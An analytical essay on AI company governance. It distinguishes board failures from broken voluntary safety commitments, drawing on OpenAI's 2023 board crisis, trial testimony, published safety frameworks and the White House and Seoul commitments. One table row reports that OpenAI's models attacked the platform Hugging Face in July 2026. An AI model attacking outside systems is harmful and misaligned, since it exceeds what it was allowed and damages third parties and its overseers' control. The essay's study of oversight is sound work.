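# Telling apart the failure of AI company boards and the failure of voluntary AI safety commitments

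## Two claims about how AI companies govern themselves

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. American law has left these companies largely free to decide when a model is safe enough to release, and they have responded to public worry in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual corporate structures meant to give people with no stake in the profits power over the company's leaders. Developers also published safety commitments that described which dangers they would test for and what they would do if they found one.

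The failure of an AI company's board and the failure of its voluntary safety commitments are separate, though critics often allege both together. Anyone judging a particular case needs to know which one occurred. A board failure occurs when the body with legal power over a company's executives lacks the information it needs, does not act, or cannot keep its decision in force. A commitment failure occurs when a company breaks a safety promise it published.

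### What would show each claim to be wrong

The claim about boards is that people with legal power over executives cannot use it when financial incentives, staff and investors are against them. Strong evidence against this would be a case where directors blocked something profitable and their decision stood even though executives or investors fought it. A board that delays a product with everyone's agreement shows that it can act, but doesn't test the claim, which is about acting under pressure. A board that never tries to block anything is harder to classify, because it may have agreed with the executives, known nothing about what they were doing, or expected to lose.

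The claim about commitments is that developers tend to break the promises in their published safety policies when keeping them would put the company at a disadvantage, such as by delaying a launch. A claim that they break every promise would be refuted by a single kept one. Testing the narrower claim requires comparing the wording in force on a given day with what the company did that day. Conduct that contradicts a promise still in force is a breach. Changing the promise itself is a revision, which does not undo an earlier breach.

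In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments (public promises that no law required) from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a systematic test of whether the companies kept them. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

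A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document, so the zeros don't establish a mass breach. A company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Because the scores measure disclosure, they neither confirm nor refute the claim about commitments.

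### Who can overrule a chief executive

A board of directors oversees a corporation. It chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for neglecting their duties. Anthropic, explaining why it departed from this model, observed that only stockholders have these rights, and that the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law therefore all push directors towards financial returns.

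A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's operating company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the public whom the purpose is meant to benefit gains no right to sue, and that courts seldom second-guess how directors balance the two. The directors of a PBC may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can make them do it. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) concludes that who picks the directors matters much more than a statement of purpose.

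OpenAI and Anthropic each gave that power to an outside body. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights, not the size of the Foundation's stake, which was 26% when the current structure took effect in October 2025. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

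The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require safety measures and halt model releases. The obvious weakness is that the overseers and the overseen are mostly the same people. Under the 2025 plan, every Foundation director except the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the for-profit company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the for-profit board.

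Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its share of the board seats grew in stages, and in 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. However, Anthropic's original design included a "failsafe" that lets a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

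### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 government summit on AI in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

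The core of a good framework, on their account, is a set of if-then rules. The developer picks a danger, for example a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and decides what test result will count as a warning. It then names the safeguards required once a model reaches that result, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on the model's answers. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back or stops training it. The rest of the document covers who makes these decisions, who checks them, and what the company will tell the public.

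Against 65 criteria, the twelve frameworks had a median score of 18%, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores rate what the companies wrote, so a low score isn't evidence of bad conduct, though it does bear on whether anyone could detect it. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and a company that has promised only to consider a step can hardly break that promise. Vague wording therefore makes a commitment failure harder to prove and a clean record less reassuring.

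Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish one and follow it. Stelling and colleagues say that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### How the two claims became one

The two claims have been treated as one since November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Later that month, in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that meaningful self-regulation, "especially through clever corporate forms, is a chimera". In one sentence, they moved from the "neutered board" to "serious doubts" about the many voluntary commitments that companies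 had made on responsible AI.

They had seen a board lose a fight, but they named no voluntary commitment that OpenAI or anyone else had broken, and the White House promises were then only four months old. Their closest example was that by 2018 OpenAI had dropped a pledge to share its plans openly from its tax filings, which revised a commitment rather than breaking it. Otherwise they argued from motive that because commercial pressure had beaten the board and bears on every promise to go slowly, no such promise is credible. That may well be right, but in 2023 it was a prediction.

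Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman and then left the board, reached a similar conclusion in The Economist on 26 May 2024. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quotes their statement that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They also called on governments to regulate. Their reasons included Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, which both concern who holds power in the company. However, "self-governance" covers both a board's right to dismiss a chief executive and a company's promise to test its models, so a reader could easily conclude that Toner and McCauley had watched both fail.

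### The case for a common cause

Work published since supports a much better argument for the merged view, starting with the board's dependence on the chief executive for information. Toner, in an interview reported in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), described the chief executive as a board's "main conduit to the company" and said that a board which cannot trust that person's word is in an impossible position. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found the same dependence in OpenAI's safety framework as it stood that year. One team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appointed after consulting the board. The panel could decide that a risk the testers had flagged needed no action, and the directors relied on the testers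 and the panel to learn of any risk. A chief executive determined to release a model could therefore use the same appointments to undermine the published commitment and to keep the board from learning of the risk.

Like OpenAI, many other AI companies left a lot to their executives. Stelling and colleagues found that the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead with a model in most of the twelve frameworks, and that nine of the companies scored 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee.

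*Amoral Drift* locates the financial danger in "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of the future profits and whom the company cannot do without. The designers of these structures had worried instead about profit-hungry shareholders, and took power away from them. Start-ups pay in equity because they have little cash, so the scarce researchers and the owners of the computers all end up with a large interest in growth. If they dislike a board's decision, they can stop the company working, whereas an ordinary shareholder can only sell or sue. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, offered them jobs. *Amoral Drift* presents this reading of the episode as speculation, since few outsiders know what motivated the staff. But the mechanism extends readily to safety frameworks,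 because the employees who must run the tests, and delay the launch if the results are bad, hold the same equity as those who signed the letter.

Competition also affects both checks. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a cautious developer does the world little good if its rivals race ahead, and that it may have to become more like them to keep its investors and engineers. By September 2026, the heads of the largest developers were publicly admitting much the same about themselves, saying that AI is improving too quickly and that no single company can hold back by itself. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) start from these admissions and argue that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are held by different parties with no structure connecting them, so nobody is in a position to refuse.

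Together, these points make a serious argument that the two failures share a cause. The same executives control what boards and voluntary commitments both depend on, and the same profit motive acts on everyone who would have to enforce them. If the cause is shared, the failures should tend to occur together, and a developer whose board gives way should also tend to break its commitments.

### The case for keeping them apart

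Two events can share a cause and still be separate problems that need different remedies, as when frost bursts pipes and causes car crashes. Even if profit explains every failure of AI company boards and of voluntary safety commitments, someone who wants to repair the damage still has to ask who failed, how anyone could show it, and what duty that person or company owed.

Directors and trustees are responsible for a board failure, along with anyone who kept them ignorant or forced them to back down. A commitment failure can happen well below the board. For example, a team might skip a test that the company had promised to run, and a board that would have been willing to act might never hear of it. A board can also lose all control over a chief executive who still keeps every published promise.

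Board failures and commitment failures require different evidence. To establish a board failure, an investigator has to find out what the directors knew, what they decided and what happened to the decision. Most of that evidence is in minutes, private messages and people's memories. To establish a commitment failure, an investigator has to compare the company's published promise with its conduct. The conduct is hard to verify, as the White House scores showed, and some promises are worded so loosely that no conduct could contradict them.

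Boards and voluntary commitments differ most in the legal duties they create. A director of a PBC must balance profit against purpose, and stockholders can sue over that balance, though with little hope of success. A nonprofit's directors answer to the attorney general. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, its trustees answer to the company and to stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift* notes that these stockholders are unlikely to complain about trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable plan. Safety frameworks created no comparable duty until SB 53, and a fine under that law falls on the company. Paying the fine would not remedy a failure to inform the board.

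Separating the two claims also makes it easier to understand the episode that led people to merge them. OpenAI's new directors answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist within days. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they cited a review, which had concluded that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about the pace of AI development or statements to investors and customers. The new directors had an interest in that finding, so it deserves some caution. But Toner's own complaint was that Altman had not been candid with the board. Both accounts could be true even if OpenAI had kept all its published safety promises.

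The two kinds of failure can overlap, because a framework usually contains promises about the board. OpenAI stated in its framework that the board could reverse executives' decisions, and Anthropic promised in its own to send certain reports to its board and to the Trust. A company that withheld such a report would both break its commitment and cause a board failure. Such cases are a reason to ask every time both whether the company broke a commitment and whether its board failed, rather than infer one answer from the other.

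### Four possible cases

Two questions with two answers each make four combinations, and recent history offers a candidate for every one.

| | Promise kept | Promise not kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Board holds** | OpenAI's SSC has formally asked for delays to two models | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally in 2026, with its board in place |
| **Board fails** | OpenAI's board could not make Altman's dismissal stick in November 2023; nobody has tied the episode to a broken safety promise | OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026; both failures are possible, neither is settled |

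The Anthropic case fits its cell only loosely, because the company revised its promise openly and gave its reasons. Whether that should count as a failure is debatable.

The evidence for the SSC's delays is thin. It comes from Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports the testimony as an encouraging sign but notes that the public does not know when the committee acted or why. Kolter said the committee also caused other delays just by asking for more data before its final review. His testimony is consistent with what OpenAI had published about the board's powers, and it counts against the blanket claim that AI company boards are ornamental. But Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback, so it has not yet faced the situation that the claim about boards describes.

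## How to tell whether a board has failed

Several kinds of board failure look alike from outside. Four questions, asked in this order, tell them apart:

1. Did the board have accurate information?
2. Did it have the legal authority to act?
3. Was it willing to act?
4. Did its decision hold?

The order of the questions matters because each answer affects how to read the next. It is unfair to call directors unwilling to deal with a danger they never heard of. If the board lacked authority, either some other body held it or nobody did, and the fault lies with whoever designed the company.

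### Evidence for each answer

The best evidence of whether a board was informed comes from comparing the minutes and papers that show what directors heard with emails or test results from the same date that show what executives knew. Minutes alone can mislead, since they record what someone told the board whether or not it was true. Testimony fills gaps, but witnesses often give it years later, when they have money or a reputation at stake. An investigator should also look for obvious questions that the directors never asked.

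To find out what a board had the power to do, an investigator reads the charter, the bylaws and any agreements with investors, many of which companies keep private. Fried and Reiter (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026) note that OpenAI never publicly filed the 2023 version of its for-profit arm's operating agreement. At Anthropic, an unpublished investors' agreement may prevent a simple board majority from making some decisions.

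Votes, resolutions and messages between directors show that a board was willing to act, but their absence is hard to interpret. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, said under oath that he had considered removing the chief executive, Sam Altman, for at least a year. According to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), he held back because "it didn't seem feasible" with the board's membership at the time, and he waited for other directors to leave. The minutes from those months might well have suggested that the board was satisfied with Altman.

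Whether a decision held is the easiest of the four to observe, but a reversal isn't always a defeat, because directors sometimes change their minds after learning something new. A reversal looks more like a defeat if pressure came before it, the facts behind the original decision hadn't changed, and the directors lost something by reversing. It also helps to check again some months later, since an executive who loses a post or board seat may quietly get it back.

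### Five days in November 2023

At noon on 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman by video call. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

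Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit arm and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but according to Fried and Reiter it learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand. It pressed privately for Altman's return, as did other investors and OpenAI's senior managers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

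The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. (*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives nearly 670 of 700, which may be an earlier count.) The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

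On the night of 21 November OpenAI announced a deal. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two newcomers, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. In a message OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

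The answer to the fourth question is therefore no. The directors had called the dismissal the only path two days earlier, no evidence clearing Altman had come out in between, and three of the four lost their seats. Sutskever expressed regret, so he at least may have changed his mind. The old board also won some concessions, since neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat in the deal and the new directors promised an independent review, but Altman was back on the board by March 2024.

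### What the directors knew

Taylor and Summers, as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

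These findings deserve some weight because WilmerHale saw so much material. But OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), and the two men who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons. This establishes that the directors meant what they wrote about Altman's candour, but not that they were right.

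Better evidence on that point emerged in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Musk lost the case. In a recorded deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events". She said the nonprofit structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

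Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others, and that he would tell one person one thing and the next the opposite. According to CTech, Sutskever had set out similar complaints in a 52-page document, which he said he wrote at the board's request. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman, in his testimony, called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

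Some of these witnesses had reasons to speak against Altman. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati now runs a rival start-up. Sutskever's interests are less clear, because he left to start a competing company but still held OpenAI shares worth around $7 billion. Even so, the board probably did not have reliable information from its chief executive, since the witnesses agree on this despite having fallen out over what to do about it.

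The OpenAI directors said they had been unable to rely on Altman, but they also misjudged how staff and Microsoft would respond to his dismissal, and that error did not depend on anyone hiding information from them. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease management problems inside OpenAI and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

### Internal approvals and published promises

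The trial also produced a dispute about OpenAI's internal deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether that was true, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in the same month as the crisis.

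Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He asked David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side was paying, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer concerned a board's duties and could not prove that the release happened as Molo described. Molo's version also conflicts with Murati's account. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she checked with Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and made sure the model went through the review anyway.

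These claims and WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not prompt the dismissal may both be right, because a director can lose trust in an executive over what he says about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. For the same reason, the finding may also be consistent with the statement in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the board's red flags.

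A skipped review would be a commitment failure only if OpenAI had publicly promised to carry it out. By November 2023 the company had made few public promises about safety. Its charter, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. No rival was plausibly in that position in 2023. In July 2023 OpenAI also pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It would have been hard to show by November that the company had broken a four-year promise.

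The White House commitments, also from July 2023, are the most relevant to the dispute. They included testing before release, but only for models more powerful overall than those already available, such as GPT-4. Whether GPT-4 Turbo qualified is debatable. OpenAI did not publish its safety framework until December.

None of these promises required OpenAI to put every model before the deployment safety board. Even if Molo's version is correct, it mainly shows that a chief executive evaded an internal control and misled colleagues about it. That would be a good reason for directors to distrust him. Calling it a commitment failure would require evidence that the model also missed testing that OpenAI had promised to the public.

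### Why legal authority was not enough

OpenAI's board does well on authority and willingness. In its announcement, OpenAI called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Fried and Reiter conclude that the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the for-profit arm and apparently owed a duty only to the mission. OpenAI had also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors used their authority and kept to their decision through a weekend of pressure.

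But the directors controlled only a legal entity, and much of an AI developer's value lies in its researchers and in computing power that someone has to keep paying for. The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there, and California law voids nearly all agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Microsoft, which supplied the computing power and much of the money, offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

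That offer of a job for every employee probably mattered more than the employees' anger, because it removed most of the risk of threatening to resign and then leaving alone. The staff's equity also gave them a reason to want the company intact. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, an employee who testified, confirmed that his stake was by then worth more than $10 million.

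If the directors had held out and the signatories had carried out their threat to leave, the board would have kept all its legal powers over a company of about 70 people. Most of the research would have moved to Microsoft, where Altman would still have led it and the board would have had no control over it. For directors who cared about safety, that might well have been worse than giving in. A stronger bylaw would not have helped, since the signatories could leave without disputing the board's right to dismiss Altman.

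The board also could not easily have avoided depending on outsiders. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers used recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders had believed massive outside investment was necessary. If they were right, OpenAI could not have pursued its mission without giving someone like Microsoft this kind of leverage.

### Poor preparation or a weak position

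The rival explanation is that these directors handled the dismissal badly and a more competent board would have won. This explanation has a lot in its favor. The directors surprised their largest investor, accused Altman publicly without giving examples, and made no full inquiry first. Murati, whom they had just put in charge, pressed them for a fuller justification. Shear, their next choice, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Sutskever, however, had already written 52 pages of such evidence.

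INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's publication, adds that the board had limited experience, had lost three members without replacing them, and had too few people with the corporate standing to deal with Microsoft. But it says the directors "were set up to fail" and puts much of the blame on whoever assembled the board, probably the founders.

The main problem with this explanation is that the best-informed people, Sutskever and Murati, both signed the letter. Sutskever had spent months collecting evidence against Altman, as he testified at the trial, and Murati had first-hand experience of what she called his deception. Murati said in her deposition that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had wanted Altman to stay. If people who already believed the accusations put the company's survival first, it's doubtful that publishing them would have persuaded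 hundreds of colleagues who had never seen the evidence.

Giving notice would also have been risky. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". With a week's warning, the two men could have made those calls before the vote.

Careful preparation might have given the board more time and even kept Microsoft neutral. Without Microsoft's offer, the threat to leave would have been much weaker. The two explanations therefore overlap, since a well-prepared board would have started by working out who could take the company away from it. The structural explanation seems better supported, though one case can't settle the matter. A case in which a board published its evidence, warned its investors and still lost would support it much more strongly.

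### Guardians who defeat their own purpose

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from the same events. They argue that directors with a social mission may do too much. Most critics of these boards say such directors will do too little, because investors, founders and staff will wear them down, and Fried and Reiter accept that this can also happen. They call these directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission.

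A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to write a bonus scheme that rewards directors for achieving it. Investors cannot discipline these directors either, because they have no power to replace them. The directors therefore have no incentive to pursue the mission well, and nobody can stop them if they pursue it badly. They may then both harm the investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, an outcome the paper calls "double trouble".

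The first example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board with nine independent directors, who elected one another and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. The independent directors say they once talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Vermont.

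In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short period, although the company had also just published disappointing results. Several lawsuits followed.

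In June 2022, Unilever gave the licensee the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors had tried to stop the sales but helped to make them permanent. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, and the new parent company introduced term limits that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct.

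Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the investors' whole stake at risk, apparently at least partly for safety. Afterwards Altman was still in charge, most of the directors had gone, and Murati and Sutskever, reportedly among the most safety-minded senior researchers, eventually left to found competitors. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors had achieved "the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", though he was not calling them bad people or saying that they had done the wrong thing.

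The paper argues that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left this risk in place. The nonprofit's directors still choose their own successors and control the company, and the company's charter requires its directors to ignore investors on safety and security. Fried and Reiter doubt that there will be another crisis soon, partly because the new directors have seen that key engineers can take their work elsewhere. But they expect the risk to grow over decades, as people no one can now predict become directors. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because it has a failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", that stockholders could use to remove the guardians.

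### Generalising from three companies

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no such investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies need profits to fund a school or medical research and so want much the same as the investors. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave only two companies whose investors had no kill switch, and both had a crisis.

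Two crises at two companies is less damning than it sounds, because they occurred over roughly 25 combined years, about 21 at Ben & Jerry's and four at OpenAI. The companies also differ greatly. Ben & Jerry's directors had narrow powers and took up a cause that, on the paper's own reading, lay outside their historical mission, while OpenAI's directors had full control and were dealing with their own chief executive's honesty. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely, and say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis. Fried has disclosed serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

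To show that guardians achieved the opposite of their aim, one has to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. This is fairly easy at Ben & Jerry's, because the licensee ended up with stronger rights than he had before. It is much harder at OpenAI, because Altman would have remained chief executive if the board had done nothing, and safety-minded staff were leaving long before 2023, some of them to found Anthropic. There is some evidence that things got worse. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience and that OpenAI disbanded two safety teams in 2024. But she also described a longer drift from research towards products, and nobody can say how much of this the failed dismissal caused. The paper says only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

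The argument also depends on why the directors acted. If WilmerHale was right that they had simply lost trust in Altman, safety may not be the right standard for judging the result. Fried and Reiter concede that people's motives are often hidden and that the directors may just not have liked him.

A deeper objection is that the guardians in both cases could be removed after all. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, takes the opposite view of the Ben & Jerry's case, arguing that the danger is "an unchecked parent corporation". Unilever could undo the board's decision because it still ran the business, much as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could undo a dismissal because they supplied what the company needed to operate. Fried and Reiter reply, in a footnote about Ben & Jerry's, that the legality of the removals there is in dispute and that for more than four years everyone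 had treated the directors as unaccountable. Even so, both boards failed at the fourth question, at least partly because the guardians had too little control over what mattered.

That makes the kill switch a less attractive solution. Fried expects guardians who know that investors can remove them to back off before a confrontation. This would protect investors from another November 2023, but the board would then fail on the third question instead of the fourth, and outsiders can't easily tell a board that has given up from one that agrees with management.

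## How to tell whether a safety commitment has been broken

It is usually easier to prove that a company broke a promise than that its board gave up, because half of the evidence is public. An investigator finds the wording in force when the company acted, works out which parts the company had to obey, and establishes what it did. The comparison has five possible results.

| Result | When it applies |
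|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what a firm promise required |
| Breached | The company's conduct contradicts a promise in force at the time |
| Revised | The company changed the promise; anything it did earlier still falls under the old wording |
| Too vague to judge | People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the company kept its word |
| Impossible to check from outside | The promise is clear enough, but only the company has the evidence |

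Vague promises are easy to confuse with clear ones that outsiders can't check. It helps to ask whether someone with every record the company holds could tell if it had broken the promise. If so, only the evidence is missing, and if not, the wording is too vague.

Most commitments bundle several promises together, so each promise needs its own result.

### The wording in force

News reports shorten promises and sometimes misdate them. AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both date to February 2024. The UK government published the commitments online on 21 May, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Anyone relying on the February date could accuse a company of breaking a promise it had not yet made.

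Wang and colleagues describe two versions of the White House commitments. When the first seven companies signed in July 2023, the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. When eight more signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company well behind OpenAI that released its best model yet without a safety report would break the September version but not the July one.

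Commitments can also expire. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments remained in effect after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. But California's SB 53 has covered some of the same issues since January 2026, so a company could now argue that parts of its 2023 commitments have expired.

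### Duties, aims and escape clauses

Some commitments require a specific act, while others require only an effort. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. A company that released a covered model without any red-teaming would have broken that commitment. The same passage also commits companies to "advancing this area of research", but almost any published paper would satisfy that.

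Even a firm commitment may require little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI rushed its GPT-4o model through internal testing in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. This is a good reason to worry about OpenAI's testing, but it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the companies had not promised any minimum amount of testing.

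Whether a company has broken a commitment can depend on which paragraph contains an exception. In paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, companies promise to be open about how they assess risks, except where this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, with no such exception. Commercial secrecy may therefore excuse a company for publishing few details of its test results, but not for refusing to say whether a government tested the model.

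A commitment's scope matters as much as its exceptions. In 2025 OpenAI said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. The July 2023 White House commitments covered models more powerful than "any currently released models, including GPT-4". GPT-4.1 was exempt if "currently" refers to the day a new model comes out, but if it refers to July 2023, OpenAI had to publish a report on any model more powerful than GPT-4. The release-day reading seems more natural because the same sentence refers to the industry frontier, so OpenAI probably did not break this commitment.

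### A deadline met and missed

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Few AI safety promises are this easy to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists and when it appeared.

OpenAI kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but it had already published one five months earlier, in December 2023, so the promise required nothing new. A kept promise is weak evidence of restraint if the company had already done the thing or wanted to do it anyway. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues examined had kept their promise to report what their models can do, which companies also do to advertise those models.

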